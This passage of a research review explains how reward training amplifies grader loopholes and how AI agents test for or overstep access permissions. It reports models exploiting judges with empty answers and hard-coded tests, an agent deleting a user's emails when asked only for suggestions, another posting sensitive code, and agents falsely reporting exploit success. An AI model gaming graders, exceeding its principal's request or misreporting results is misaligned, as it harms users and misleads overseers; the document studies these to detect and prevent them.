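The part of the formula containing *q* is never negative. It arises because hacks earn reward too, so the more of them the model already produces, the harder training pushes towards them. The other part measures a side effect of learning the task. It is positive when the changes that favour correct answers over rejected ones also favour hacks over correct answers. In the Easter task, for example, learning to get the dates for 2024 to 2026 right might promote tables of dates faster than it promotes the calendar rule.

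This side effect can also be negative, and if it is strong enough, the share of hacks shrinks. If the two parts cancel, the share stays constant, which would fit the flat line in Zhang's experiment, though the training there did not satisfy the theory's assumptions. The condition also describes only a single moment in training, so the share can fall early and rise later.

### Why the grader's verdicts are not enough

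Moya and colleagues prove that a developer cannot, in general, detect the problem by watching training if the grader is the only source of information about correctness. This holds even if the developer records every question, answer and verdict, along with all of the model's internal parameters.

If one client needs the Easter function only for 2024 to 2026 and another needs it for every year, the three-row table is correct for the first client and a hack for the second. If both clients use the same prompt and the same three tests, and training starts from the same model, the resulting records will have the same statistical pattern. A monitor with access only to those records cannot distinguish the first client's success from the second client's failure.

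By the same reasoning, a developer who knows that some accepted answers are wrong still cannot be sure that a monitor will identify them from the record. An automatic correction based only on the record also cannot be guaranteed to reduce hacks without reducing correct answers, because a correction that helps one client could harm the other.

These are worst-case results because they consider every intent that fits the grader's verdicts, including very strange ones. In practice, someone who opens the file and finds three rows of dates would suspect a shortcut. That person would be relying on knowledge of what people usually want from an Easter function, which did not come from the grader.

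Moya and colleagues also tested the theory on a small language model. The task was to replace a sequence of digits according to given rules, but the grader checked only the last two digits. By the end of training, the grader accepted 99.4% of the model's answers on test questions, although only 2.2% were correct. The researchers had made cheating easy, since every prompt contained a wrong answer with the right final digits and the model had already practised copying it. The result shows that a model can score almost perfectly while getting nearly every answer wrong, but it is little evidence of how often this happens in ordinary training.

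The researchers then repeated the training, but audited some of the accepted answers to check whether they were really correct, and used the results to steer the model away from hacks. When they audited about a quarter of the accepted answers, 95.2% of the model's answers on test questions were correct.

Detecting a false acceptance therefore requires information from outside the grader. Rajan used reference fixes, and Zhang used a larger set of tests. Similarly, a tester on the invoicing site relies on knowing who owns each invoice. Fuzzing, which feeds a grader many generated answers, can show which ones it accepts, but not which of those are wrong.

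The outside source can be wrong too. Some of Zhang's extra tests rejected correct programs. In 15 of the training patches Rajan examined, the agent followed the bug report more closely than the reference fix did.

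## How optimisation finds loopholes it was not told to seek

Suppose a model is learning to write the Easter function, and the grader is the three tests for 2024 to 2026. In a common training method called GRPO, the model writes several programs, say eight, for the same task. The grader scores each program 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. The training algorithm calculates each program's "advantage" by subtracting the group's average score from the program's score and dividing the result by the standard deviation of the group's scores. It then adjusts the model's parameters so that programs with a positive advantage become more likely and the others less likely. The model samples from these new probabilities when it next gets a similar task.

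Suppose six of the eight programs fail, one passes by applying the calendar rule correctly, and one passes with the three-row table. The average score is 0.25. The two passing programs each get an advantage of about +1.62, and the six failing ones each get about −0.54. The update therefore makes both the calendar rule and the table more likely. As Gupta and Joshi note, GRPO amplifies whatever the grader accepts, including programs it accepts wrongly.

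The model can learn to exploit the tests without knowing that they are incomplete. If it writes the table once, perhaps because it couldn't work out the rule, and the grader passes it, training makes the model more likely to write such a table again.

Searches that involve no language model also find loopholes. Dharna and colleagues describe a 2002 experiment in which Bird and Layzell removed the capacitors that an oscillating circuit normally needs, then used an evolutionary algorithm to build one that oscillates 25,000 times a second. The algorithm repeatedly varies designs and keeps the high scorers. One design scored almost perfectly by acting as a radio receiver that amplified signals from nearby computers. The score rewarded a strong output that looked steady for two milliseconds, and the amplified signal met that test.

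### Predicting which loophole comes first

A grader may have many weaknesses. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, propose a way to predict which one a model will exploit first. Training can reinforce a loophole only if the model tries it and the grader accepts it, so they multiply the two rates:

exposure = *N* × propensity × false-acceptance rate.

Here *N* is the number of answers the model writes in one training step, propensity is the share of those answers that try the loophole, and the false-acceptance rate is the share of those attempts that the grader accepts. Exposure is the expected number of rewarded loophole attempts per step when training begins.

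Suppose the model writes 256 answers per step. In 2% of them, the text claims that advanced algorithms were used and declares the answer correct, and the grader accepts these answers 61% of the time. That yields 256 × 0.02 × 0.61, or about 3.1 rewards per step. Another 1% of answers state that a theorem proves them correct, and the grader accepts these 90% of the time, which yields about 2.3 rewards. The model should learn to make the algorithm claim sooner, although the grader accepts the theorem claim at a higher rate.

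Lyu and colleagues tested the formula on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, which they trained on maths problems with another AI model as the only judge. They studied 14 kinds of empty answer already known to fool such judges, including a lone opening brace and the words "Thought process:". Before training, they submitted each kind of answer to each judge on 471 problems to measure the false-acceptance rates. They measured propensity by sampling thousands of answers from the model.

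The model almost never produced these answers by itself. Only 19 of 174,760 responses fell into any of the 14 kinds. The researchers therefore added examples of them to a short round of fine-tuning before the main training. Each kind made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the fine-tuning examples, and the researchers rotated these shares so that a kind common in one run was rare in another.

They ran 36 main training runs, three of them without planted patterns. They counted a pattern as exploited once judge-accepted wrong answers of that kind had risen by at least five percentage points at two consecutive checks. This happened in 12 runs. In six more runs, they planted only two patterns, chosen so that exposure gave a different prediction from one of the simpler measures. The table shows how often each measure identified the first pattern the model exploited.

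| Prediction based on | Main runs with exploitation (12) | Two-pattern runs (6) |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 | 6 |
| False-acceptance rate alone | 6 | 2 |
| Propensity alone | 2 | 4 |

One of the two-pattern runs closely resembled the worked example. The model tried the "advanced algorithms" answer 2.1% of the time, and the judge accepted 61% of those attempts. It tried the "theorem" answer 0.6% of the time, and the judge accepted 90%. The exposures were 3.3 for "advanced algorithms" and 1.4 for "theorem", and the model exploited the "advanced algorithms" answer first, starting at step 60.

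Exposure also helped predict when exploitation would begin. In the main runs, a pattern was typically rewarded several hundred times before it became established, and doubling the exposure roughly halved the time this took.

A judge's general accuracy was a poor guide to how easily it could be exploited. One judge, fine-tuned from another, graded ordinary answers more accurately than the original (97.9% against 93.3%), but it accepted a lone brace as an answer on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the original. On hard problems, the trained model exploited the more accurate judge in all three runs and the less accurate one in only one.

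The planting limits what the experiment can show. Planted answers made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples in the main runs, but only 3% to 3.8% in the two-pattern runs. In the three runs without planting, the model exploited nothing in 300 steps. Even if a judge had accepted every empty answer, the model's natural rate of giving them would have produced an exposure below 0.03, about 70 times lower than that of any pattern it exploited first. The 12 main runs with exploitation also started from only three fine-tuned models, so they aren't 12 independent tests. The results are good evidence about which of several known tricks a model ends up exploiting when it already uses them occasionally, but much weaker evidence about how a larger model comes to try a new one.

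The results for the planted words in Egashira and colleagues' experiment also support this. Gupta and Joshi report that the damage tracked how often the model used the word at the start, multiplied by how much the word improved its reward. The model did not learn to exploit a trigger that worked only half the time.

### Why exploitation appeared only on hard problems

Lyu and colleagues compared 12 pairs of runs that were identical except that one run in each pair used hard problems and the other used easy ones. The original model had solved each hard problem once or twice in eight attempts, and each easy one five to seven times. In seven pairs, the model exploited the judge on the hard problems but not on the easy ones, and no pair showed the reverse.

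The comparison within each group offers an explanation. If the grader accepts a share *a* of the eight answers to a problem, each accepted answer gets an advantage of

√(7(1 − *a*) / (8*a*)).

Each passing answer gets about 1.62 when two pass, but about 0.72 when five pass. A successful trick therefore affects the model more when few other answers succeed.

A trick also has to do better than the model's ordinary answers. Early in training, the judges with exploitable weaknesses accepted 61% to 67% of all answers to easy problems, so a trick that worked 61% of the time offered no benefit on those problems. They accepted only 19% to 23% of answers to hard problems, where the same trick passed about three times as often as an ordinary answer. The hard and easy problems came from different mixes of sources, which may explain some of the difference.

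The average reward changes during training, so exposure predicts only the first loophole. Once most of the model's answers use the trick that works 61% of the time, that trick earns about the average reward, and one that works 90% of the time earns more. Four of the two-pattern runs began with the more frequent but less reliable trick. In three of them, the more reliable trick later replaced it. In the fourth, the model had stopped producing the more reliable trick, so training could not reinforce it.

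*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) found a related effect in programming tasks. It recorded 325 training runs on models with 0.6 or 4 billion parameters, using graders with one of two deliberate loopholes. A model could replace the real tests with its own, or it could hard-code the answers to the example tests, as the three-row Easter table does. The paper measured how long it took for at least half of a model's answers to be hacks.

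Hacking took over sooner when the model wrote more answers per problem, which gave it more chances to find the loophole. Training on easy problems before hard ones could also make hacking take over sooner. Deng and colleagues suggest that this order leaves the hard problems for late in training, when few correct answers compete with hacks. They built a simulator of these dynamics and used it to choose better orderings of the same problems. With these orderings, the models trained almost twice as long, on average, before hacking took over.

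A model that hacked more often before training did not always reach that point sooner. This qualifies the exposure result without contradicting it, because exposure ranks the loopholes within a single run. Deng and colleagues instead compared runs with different models and training settings, which also affect how fast a model learns.

### Why a widely useful trick spreads

Zhang's scattered grading errors did not spread during training, but a planted word that worked on every problem did. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) tested this difference directly in *Wrong the Same Way*. They trained a tiny model of about 100,000 parameters on 64 multiplication problems such as 7 × 8. The grader accepted the right answer and one wrong answer for each problem, so its overall error rate was the same in every run. In some runs every problem had a different wrong answer, and in others all 64 shared the same one.

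Before training, about 13% of the answers that earned a reward were wrong. After training, the share was 2.5% when each wrong answer earned a reward on only one problem, and 16% when the same wrong answer earned a reward on all of them.

This happens because a model uses the same parameters for every problem. An update that rewards the answer "99" on one problem also makes it slightly more likely on the others, while an update that penalises it on another problem makes it less likely everywhere. An answer that is rewarded on one problem and penalised on 63 will therefore usually become less likely overall. Li and colleagues checked this by giving each problem its own parameters, and the effect of problems sharing a wrong answer disappeared.

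The 16% average comes from ten runs with a shared wrong answer, in which the final figure ranged from 2% to 56%. The median was 11%, slightly below the starting level. At a higher learning rate, all ten runs ended above the starting level. Widely accepted errors consistently did better than narrowly accepted ones, but whether they grew in absolute terms depended on the training settings.

The finding fits the exposure formula, because a pattern's false-acceptance rate measures how many problems it works on. It also suggests why hard-coding is a more dangerous habit than ordinary error. In the runs where Deng and colleagues showed the example tests, genuine but wrong programs were fairly common among the answers that passed only those examples. Clear hard-coding was much rarer, yet it came to dominate. Copying the examples into the code works on almost any problem that displays them, whereas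 a mistake about the calendar helps only with problems about Easter.

### Loopholes in simulated regulations

In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) asked whether reward training would also lead models to find gaps in laws and contracts. They built SocioHack, a set of 72 simulated settings. Thirty-two come from real rules that were later amended to close loopholes. The researchers removed the amendments and kept them as an answer key. Another 20 settings contain planted loopholes, and the last 20 retell those in invented worlds, such as a magical academy.

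In one of the real settings, the model plans a trip for an airline passenger. It earns a point for every dollar saved and 50 points for arriving. The prompt contains the airline's rules, the scoring and a request for a high score, but doesn't mention loopholes. The model writes its plan in ordinary prose. Another AI model, acting as the simulator, matches the plan to actions on a hidden list, works out their consequences from hidden rules, and calculates the score.

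The model writes six plans per round for ten rounds, and training makes the higher-scoring plans more likely. Whenever a plan exploits a loophole, the researchers' system adds a rule against it to the prompt, and later plans that break the rule earn nothing. One airline plan recommended hidden-city ticketing, which means buying a cheaper ticket to a more distant city and getting off at the connection. It also advised travelling with only carry-on luggage, since checked bags would continue to the final destination.

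Liu, Mou and colleagues compared training with three kinds of search that left the model unchanged. Each could test the same number of plans. The table shows recall, the percentage of amendments in the answer key that match at least one plan found.

| Method | Real rules | Planted loopholes | Invented worlds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write all the plans in one batch | 53.75 | 44.15 | 60.60 |
| Prompt repeatedly, adding a rule after each loophole | 42.81 | 46.46 | 50.92 |
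| Combine and vary the best plans | 53.44 | 52.39 | 59.49 |
| Train the model on its scores | 61.25 | 51.95 | 52.10 |

The trained model found the most loopholes in the real rules. The list of added rules could have hinted at where to look, but repeated prompting used the same kind of list and had the lowest recall. Most of the discoveries didn't need training, though. The unchanged model matched more than half of the real amendments when it wrote 60 plans, and training added 7.5 percentage points.

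Training had no such lead in the other settings, and in the invented worlds it did worse than writing a single batch. Liu, Mou and colleagues attribute this to having built each of those settings around a planted loophole, which leaves less to learn once the model has found it. Another possibility is that the model had read about some of the real loopholes before the experiment, since all of them are publicly documented. Memory alone can't explain the results, because every method also matched at least half of the amendments in the invented worlds.

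The model often refused when the researchers asked outright for a way to "hack this system", but almost never when they asked for a high score, even though its plans then exploited the same kinds of weakness. When later asked to review the loopholes it had found during training, it flagged only 37% of them as exploitative. It may have recognised others without flagging them, but training rewarded the plans either way.

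### How the matches were judged

A plan and an amendment rarely use the same words, so an AI judge decided whether the plan exploited the weakness that the amendment closed. To check the judge, two people independently labelled 100 pairs of plans and amendments. They agreed on 83, and a third person settled the others. The judge's answer matched the final human label on 93 of the 100.

In three of its seven errors, it credited a plan that merely obeyed the later rule, for example by removing pre-ticked consent boxes from a website. In the other four, it missed a plan that depended on a condition the amendment had removed without naming it. A broad plan can also match many amendments at once. The airline plan matched nine of the ten in its answer key, so high recall doesn't necessarily mean the model worked out each loophole separately.

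The simulator is another possible source of error, because a plan could score well by exploiting its mistakes instead of a gap in the regulation. When human reviewers labelled the simulator's readings of plans, 89.8% of their labels were approvals. The researchers also showed the model pairs of plans and asked which one the simulator would score higher. It was right 53.7% of the time, little better than guessing, which they take as evidence that it wasn't exploiting biases in the simulator's scoring. That inference is weak, because training can reinforce a quirk of the grader without the model being able to predict it, just as evolution found the radio signals without any knowledge of radio.

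Even a perfect reading of each plan would leave out much of what happens to a loophole in practice, because the simulator includes only the actions and consequences that its builders wrote down. An airline might notice a pattern of missed connections, for example, or a court might reject a literal reading of a contract. Liu, Mou and colleagues therefore present their results as evidence for a mechanism, not as an estimate of real-world damage.

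### After someone closes a loophole

Closing one loophole changes which of the others yields the most reward. In two runs, Lyu and colleagues made the grader reject whichever pattern the model had exploited first in an earlier run. The model exploited a different pattern, after a delay of only 10 steps in one run and 20 in the other. Exposure correctly predicted the replacement in one run. In the other, the pattern with the highest remaining exposure worked only slightly more often than an ordinary answer, and the model exploited a different one.

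Liu, Mou and colleagues extended five of their settings from 10 rounds to 100. The number of loopholes found kept growing until the end, reaching between 12 for basketball salary limits and 65 for airline tickets. But scores usually peaked early, and in three of the five settings the best plan appeared by round 12.

Later plans often kept the same trick and adopted the language of the new rules. The researchers found this in the drug patent and credit card settings, and explain that many of the added rules banned a visible feature of a plan but not its mechanism. On the invoicing site, this would be like blocking Ana's request for invoice 1042 without adding an ownership check, so that she could still open 1043. The site's developers know which relation to check, while a regulator may have to identify it from a series of abuses.

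If many later plans reuse an old trick, the count of 65 loopholes overstates the number of separate weaknesses. In the final round, the pass rate was zero in four of the five settings, which suggests that the accumulated patches eventually left the model little room. Larger penalties were less effective. Across the real rules, making penalties up to 20 times as severe delayed the first loophole but hardly changed how many amendments the model's plans eventually matched.

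Similar cycles appear in other kinds of training. Dharna and colleagues describe a simulated game of hide-and-seek in which the hiders learned to pick up a wall and run away with it forever. The researchers enclosed the playing area and penalised leaving it. Later, the seekers learned to ride on boxes to get over the hiders' defences, and the hiders learned to push ramps through the new walls.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that by spring 2026, reward hacks and faulty configurations were appearing in the company's training tasks faster than staff could remove or fix them. Anthropic stopped changing its training tasks for about a month and flagged more than 10% of those in use for problems including reward hacking and broken tasks. Earlier in the year, it had discarded three days of training on one model after seeing signs of reward hacking. Discarding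 training removes any reward hack the model learned during it, but the model can learn the hack again unless someone repairs the task.

### Using the search as an audit

Liu, Mou and colleagues argue that regulators could use the same search before a rule takes effect, by training a model to score well under a simulated version of the rule and examining the plans it produces. Their main evidence is that training matched over half of the historical amendments, many of which came only after people had exploited the rules.

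The paper's most detailed example concerns American drug patents. The first rule its system added in response to the model's plans resembled a 2003 law that limited drug companies to one automatic 30-month delay for each application to sell a generic version. The next rules resembled limits on paying competitors to postpone their generics, a practice the Supreme Court opened to antitrust challenge in 2013. Later ones resembled bills that Congress has not passed.

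This is one hand-picked case, and the researchers describe the match with the historical order as a tendency. The model may also have read about these reforms, which would make rediscovering them easier than finding a weakness in a newly drafted law. An auditor would care most about plans that match no known amendment. These made up 12.8% of the distinct plans that training produced on the real rules, but the answer key can't show which of them would work. Liu, Mou and colleagues say human experts would have to check each proposed loophole before anyone acted on it.

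## How automated testers look for unintended permissions

A model in training gets a reward whenever a loophole works, which is why exposure could predict which loophole it would exploit first. A program testing the invoicing site gets no such signal. When it logs in as Ana and opens Ben's invoice, the response looks normal, so the program can recognise the violation only if it already has the site's policy.

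Software testers use the term "oracle problem" for the difficulty of knowing whether a program's output for a given input is correct (Sahin, Zhang and Arcuri, 2026, *Enhancing REST API Fuzzing with Access Policy Violation Checks and Injection Attacks*). Crashes are easy to judge because they are almost always unwanted. Developers can find memory errors with sanitizers, tools that detect forbidden memory accesses in any application. Liu and colleagues note that broken access control has no such universal check.

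### Fuzzers

A fuzzer sends a program large numbers of generated inputs and watches for failures. Random requests rarely get far into a web service, because many requests need an identifier from an earlier request. The fuzzer in *REST-ler* (Atlidakis, Godefroid and Polishchuk, 2018) therefore reads the service's interface specification, a machine-readable list of the requests it accepts and the responses to expect. If one request creates a blog post and returns its number, and another needs that number, the fuzzer sends them in that order. It builds longer chains one request at a time and drops any chain the server refuses.

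This fuzzer found new bugs in GitLab, a platform for hosting code, but it could detect a bug only when the server returned the code for an internal error. It would miss a server sending Ana the wrong invoice, because that response doesn't include the error code.

A year later, the same researchers had a fuzzer test four general rules, including that one user must not be able to access a resource created by another. The fuzzer found new bugs in Microsoft's Azure and Office 365 services, as Atlidakis, Godefroid and Polishchuk report in *Checking Security Properties of Cloud Services REST APIs* (2019).

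This rule, like BolaRay's access patterns, is a guess about the designers' intent, and Sahin and colleagues consider it too strict. Administrators often need access to other people's records, forum moderators may delete other people's posts, and two parents may share one child's kindergarten application. Testers can't settle such cases from the interface specification, because it lists the available requests but not who may make them.

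Sahin and colleagues' fuzzer looks for inconsistencies in which requests a server refuses. If a server forbids a user to delete a record but lets the same user overwrite it, a developer has probably forgotten a check. This test needs no written policy, but it only works if the server refuses at least one request. If the invoicing site let every customer read, change and delete every invoice, the fuzzer would have no inconsistency to find. The fuzzer reliably caught the inconsistency in a small program built to contain it. The results reported for eight deliberately insecure applications include other faults, but none of this kind.

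### Language models that plan the tests

In 2024, Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described BOLABuster, a method that uses a language model for much of the planning. The model reads the interface specification and identifies requests that name a particular record, such as an invoice or a medical visit. It then works out which other requests must come first and writes a script involving two users. In one example, Alice comments on an article and Bob tries to delete her comment. The model analyzes the results, and a person checks any flaw it reports.

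BOLABuster found 15 vulnerable functions in Easy!Appointments, a scheduling program for small businesses. It also found that users with the "maintainer" role in Harbor, a system for storing packaged software, could change project information. Harbor's official documentation reserved those changes for administrators, so in this case the intended permissions were written down. Unit 42 gave no figures for false alarms or missed flaws, so it is hard to judge how well the method worked overall.

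### Language models that read the code

A tester with access to the source code can look for missing permission checks directly. For *Can LLMs Detect IDORs?* (2025), Semgrep, a company that sells code-scanning software, asked coding agents to do this in real open-source applications. The agents found 15 previously unknown flaws and raised 93 false alarms.

Some false alarms were about data that anyone was supposed to see, such as public profiles. In others, the agent overlooked an existing check. The most successful agent, Claude Code with the Sonnet 4 model, was wrong in all 37 of its reports on code that spread its checks over several files or left them to the web framework. Its correct reports were all about simpler code, where the check was missing or would have been in a single function or file.

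These are a vendor's results on older models with a simple prompt. Semgrep (2026) later tested Mythos, a newer Anthropic model, which found only 13.9% of the known flaws, though 80.1% of its reports were correct. Semgrep's own product found 59.9% of the flaws, and 57.5% of its reports were correct. Semgrep had an interest in that comparison, and the two studies used different sets of flaws. Still, the Mythos figures suggest that missed flaws have become a bigger problem than false alarms.

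The misses may partly reflect the models' training data. Semgrep's *Grounded or Gamed?* (2026) tested five models on an application with 27 known flaws, chosen for its difficulty. Each model scanned it five times, and all five missed the same 19 flaws. They found missing ownership checks in the code for downloading files but overlooked the same omission in the code for documents and prompts. Semgrep attributes this to file downloads being the standard example in tutorials. Its own scanner found only two of the 19.

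An agent may also miss flaws because it stops searching too early. Duarte and colleagues asked an agent to audit applications containing 30 known access-control flaws, and it found three. The same model found 19 when their tool, ABSENTIA, made it examine each type of request the server handles in turn. Without ABSENTIA, the agent could take 200 steps per application but used 59 on average, and it ended 24 of the 30 runs by declaring itself finished. ABSENTIA's reports still needed review, since an AI verifier confirmed only 51% of them.

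### A benchmark with the names removed

An agent may also find a published flaw because its training data included a description of it. *Discovery or Memorization?* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces AnonVul, a benchmark designed to reduce this problem. It contains 132 real business-logic flaws from open-source software advisories published between January 2025 and March 2026. Each flaw is in a working copy of the application that has no internet access and contains invented users and data.

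The researchers removed or changed product names, version numbers and other identifying details, including combinations of addresses and settings that could reveal the product. They kept the roles, permissions and workflows because an agent needs them to work out what the application is for. They replayed a known exploit in each altered copy to check that the flaw was still there.

One case comes from Graylog, a program for managing system logs, which AnonVul renames "operations-console". An ordinary user should only be able to create an access token, a string that lets a program act on the user's behalf, for their own account. The faulty code checks whether the requester may create tokens, but not whose account the token is for, so an ordinary user can obtain a token with an administrator's powers. The server's reply looks the same as when users create tokens for themselves.

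To grade this case, AnonVul's oracle must check more than the reply. A hidden recorder logs who made the request and whose token the application issued. The oracle reports success only if someone without the necessary permission obtains a working token for another person. Oracles for other flaws check whether stored data has changed, whether protected information has reached the wrong user, or whether the application has triggered an outside event.

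Human reviewers checked each description of the violation against the original advisory, the faulty code and the fix. The researchers then confirmed that the known exploit triggered the oracle in the faulty version but not the fixed one. They later reviewed the records of all the agents' attempts and found no wrong verdicts.

AnonVul can be this precise because people had already found and fixed every flaw in it. Its oracles don't solve the oracle problem for new software, where there is no advisory describing what should have been forbidden. They also don't count any other flaws an agent finds.

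### How many flaws the agents found

Yang and colleagues tested six AI systems. Each made two attempts at every flaw, one with only the running application and one with the source code as well. An attempt could last up to 20 minutes and cost up to $5. The table shows the percentage of attempts that succeeded.

| Model | Without source code | With source code | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 19.70 | 26.52 | 23.11 |
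| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 15.91 | 21.21 | 18.56 |
| GPT-5.4 | 11.36 | 25.00 | 18.18 |
| GLM 5.2 | 13.64 | 21.21 | 17.42 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 4.55 | 6.82 | 5.68 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 1.52 | 7.58 | 4.55 |
| All six | 11.11 | 18.06 | 14.58 |

Access to source code helped every system, but GPT-5.4 gained 13.64 percentage points and Kimi K2.6 only 2.27. Together, the systems found 63 of the 132 flaws. They did better on flaws in access control than on flaws in the order or handling of workflow steps.

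The agents' claims of success were unreliable. In 45.5% of its attempts, MiniMax M2.5 submitted a program meant to demonstrate the flaw, but only 10% of those submissions produced the forbidden effect. One submission printed a message confirming a vulnerability even when the application's responses indicated failure.

### What a product's name adds

Yang and colleagues restored the software names for 20 flaws, without revealing the advisory or the exploit, and reran all six systems with and without source code. The success rate rose from 51 of 240 attempts (21.25%) to 98 of 240 (40.83%).

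The biggest change was on Copyparty, a file-sharing program, where two of 12 attempts succeeded under the invented name and all 12 succeeded under the real one. A real name could also mislead the model, as when Kimi K2.6 tested Gitea, a code-hosting platform, under its real name and spent the attempt pursuing older, unrelated flaws. Across the 20 cases, 64 attempts changed from failure to success and 17 from success to failure.

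Memorised flaws do not account for the whole increase. In 31.3% of the attempts with names restored, the agent explicitly drew on earlier knowledge of the software, and in 24.2% that included knowledge or guesses about its vulnerabilities. But an agent that recognises a product may also know how its ordinary functions work, as a human specialist would. In a successful attempt on Copyparty, the agent recalled the program's search function before it found the flaw. That knowledge is an advantage for a company testing well-known software, but it would help much less with a private application that the model has never read about.

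The researchers chose the 20 flaws for a balanced mix of earlier successes and failures, so the increase may be larger or smaller across all 132.

### Why most attempts failed

Of the 1,584 attempts in the main experiment, 1,353 failed. Yang and colleagues examined the record of each failure and assigned it a main cause.

| Cause of failure | Share of failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Not working out who should be denied what | 34.59% | The agent never asked whether a read-only collaborator should see an unpublished release |
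| Losing control of the test | 24.24% | The agent kept trying invented order numbers and never created a real order to test |
| Following the wrong lead | 22.25% | The agent pursued exposed installation files instead of checking access to another group's data |
| Misjudging a result | 14.41% | The agent took a success code as proof of a breach, although the page reported that access was unauthorized |
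| Not using evidence already found | 4.51% | The agent noticed that the code let users stop a job without an ownership check, but never tried it |

The example of the unpublished release comes from Gitea. A collaborator with read-only permission can exploit the flaw with one ordinary request. Claude Opus 4.8 found it without source code. GPT-5.4, with the same access, reported four real defects but did not identify that the release was unpublished or that this collaborator should not have it. In the first section's terms, it could infer from the server's responses which requests belonged to *A*, but it had not determined *I*.

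The causes of failure varied between models. Failing to work out the rule accounted for 59.1% of Claude Opus 4.8's failures but only 20.8% of those of GPT-5.4, which more often followed the wrong lead. Kimi K2.6 mostly failed by losing control of its tests. The categories also overlap, because an agent that hasn't understood the rule is likely to follow a wrong lead. The 34.59% figure is therefore best read as a rough estimate.

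An agent can identify what to test and still spoil the test. In one attempt with the product's name restored, GLM 5.2 set out to test whether one user could delete another's passkey, a credential used for logging in. It first deleted the passkey from the owner's account, which left nothing for the other user to delete.

### Why a larger budget helped little

To see whether the time and cost limits were holding the agents back, Yang and colleagues chose ten flaws that all six systems had missed. They raised the limits to 60 minutes and $50 and added two newer models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. Eight of the 160 planned attempts succeeded, covering three of the ten flaws.

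Five of those eight successes came within the original limits of 20 minutes and $5, so something other than the larger budget must explain them, such as a newer model or a luckier attempt. GPT-5.6 Sol, which was not in the main experiment, produced four of the eight.

Extra time was often wasted, and the unsuccessful runs suggest this was because the agents could send many requests without getting any response that pointed towards the right rule. On n8n, a tool for automating office tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol tried 10,000 identifiers and several familiar types of attack, but never identified the permission it needed to test. On the documentation platform XWiki, Kimi K2.6 made 138 tool calls and kept returning to guesses about past vulnerabilities.

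The researchers had picked flaws that every system had already missed, so the experiment provides little evidence about easier flaws, which an agent might have missed only because it ran out of time. The AI companies' safeguards also blocked 21 of the 160 attempts, including all 20 by GPT-6 Astra. Those refusals reflect the companies' policies on cybersecurity requests and provide no evidence about what the model could do.

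The best overall rate, 23.11%, is not an upper limit on current ability, because it comes from short attempts by models that newer ones have since overtaken, and each system had only one attempt per flaw in each setting. When the researchers repeated 20 selected attempts, five of the ten that had succeeded failed, and all ten that had failed did so again. The researchers had deliberately included the five reversals, so these figures don't give a general rate, but they show that a single attempt can be misleading. The time and money that testing requires explain some of these choices. Even with the short limits, one pass through the benchmark allowed for up to 528 hours of agent time and $7,920.

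### A finding in a live system

Wiz's *The Red Agent POV* describes a much quicker success outside a benchmark. Wiz sells cloud-security software, including an AI agent that searches for flaws in its customers' systems and on the public internet. Wiz says the agent started with only an airline's web address and, within 15 minutes and without human guidance, gained access to passengers' bookings as an anonymous visitor. The bookings covered two years and included names, dates of birth and billing addresses. The same access would have let a visitor change or cancel trips.

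The flaw was a missing check on individual bookings, much like the one on the invoicing site. The agent had little to work out about the intended policy, since no airline wants strangers to read its passengers' travel records. Many of the AnonVul flaws depend on narrower rules, such as whether a certain collaborator may see a certain release. This difference could explain why an agent can expose an airline's bookings in 15 minutes while similar systems miss most of the benchmark's flaws in 20 minutes.

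Wiz's report also describes only one success, chosen by the company that sells the agent. It omits how often the agent found nothing or raised a false alarm, so its result can't be compared with AnonVul's success rates. Wiz argues that any attacker with access to a leading AI model could do the same. One case can't establish that, but it is evidence that a simple missing check in a live system may not stay hidden for long.

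## When an agent pursuing a goal uses access it was not granted

Wiz sent its agent to look for flaws, but an agent can also come across an open permission while doing another job and use it. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Emily, who asks an AI agent to look through her work inbox and suggest which messages she could archive or delete. The agent returns a list of suggestions, but it has already archived several threads and deleted a handful of emails. The deleted emails turn out to be promotions, so Emily has lost nothing important, but she had asked only for suggestions.

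Unlike the invoicing site, the email service isn't missing a check. Emily is allowed to delete her own mail, and the agent was using her account. The agent crossed a limit set by her request. Zhang, Li and colleagues call the person an agent acts for its "principal", and they distinguish what an agent is able to do, such as delete a file, from what it has permission to do.

In the first section's terms, *A* contains everything the email service accepts from Emily's account, and *I* contains only what her request covers. *A* stays the same from day to day, but *I* changes with each request. If Emily had told the agent to clear out her promotions, the same deletions would have been in *I*. Ordinary software usually defines what is allowed through roles and permissions, which give a definite yes or no, but a request in everyday language often leaves unclear what it covers.

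An agent can overstep by doing too much or by looking at too much. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) gives the examples of phoning the airport without being asked and reading someone's bank activity to help budget for a trip. Either might be useful to the user, so a grader that scores only the result may give the agent a better score for overstepping. In that case, the same action involves a gap in both the permissions and the reward.

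### A benchmark built from reported cases

Zhang, Li and colleagues built AuthorizationBench to measure how often agents exceed their instructions. They collected 44 real cases from sources such as online forums, news reports and research papers, and turned each into a working task. They then made 242 variations by changing the setting, the stakes or the pressure on the agent, bringing the total to 286.

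Each task in the benchmark has an "authorization contract" with three parts: the principal's instruction, the criteria for completing the task, and a list of forbidden actions that the agent never sees. In one task, the agent must find out why a program won't compile. It may read a help forum but may not post there from the user's account. One agent posted a reply containing sensitive code and then reported the correct fix. The benchmark records the completed task and the forbidden action separately.

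The test environment never blocks forbidden actions, but the agent can always finish the task without them. The agent can also ask a simulated user questions. The user refuses any forbidden action the agent proposes but doesn't warn it in advance.

The researchers tested four models, each at two levels of reasoning effort and in three harnesses, the programs that give a model its tools and run it step by step. Another AI model judged the resulting 6,864 trajectories. A person who labelled 100 of them agreed with its verdict on forbidden actions in 97. In one disagreement, an AI agent that had to send a musician's performance dates to a booking agent also sent the venues, cities and ticket tiers. The person considered this overstepping, while the AI judge treated the extra details as context.

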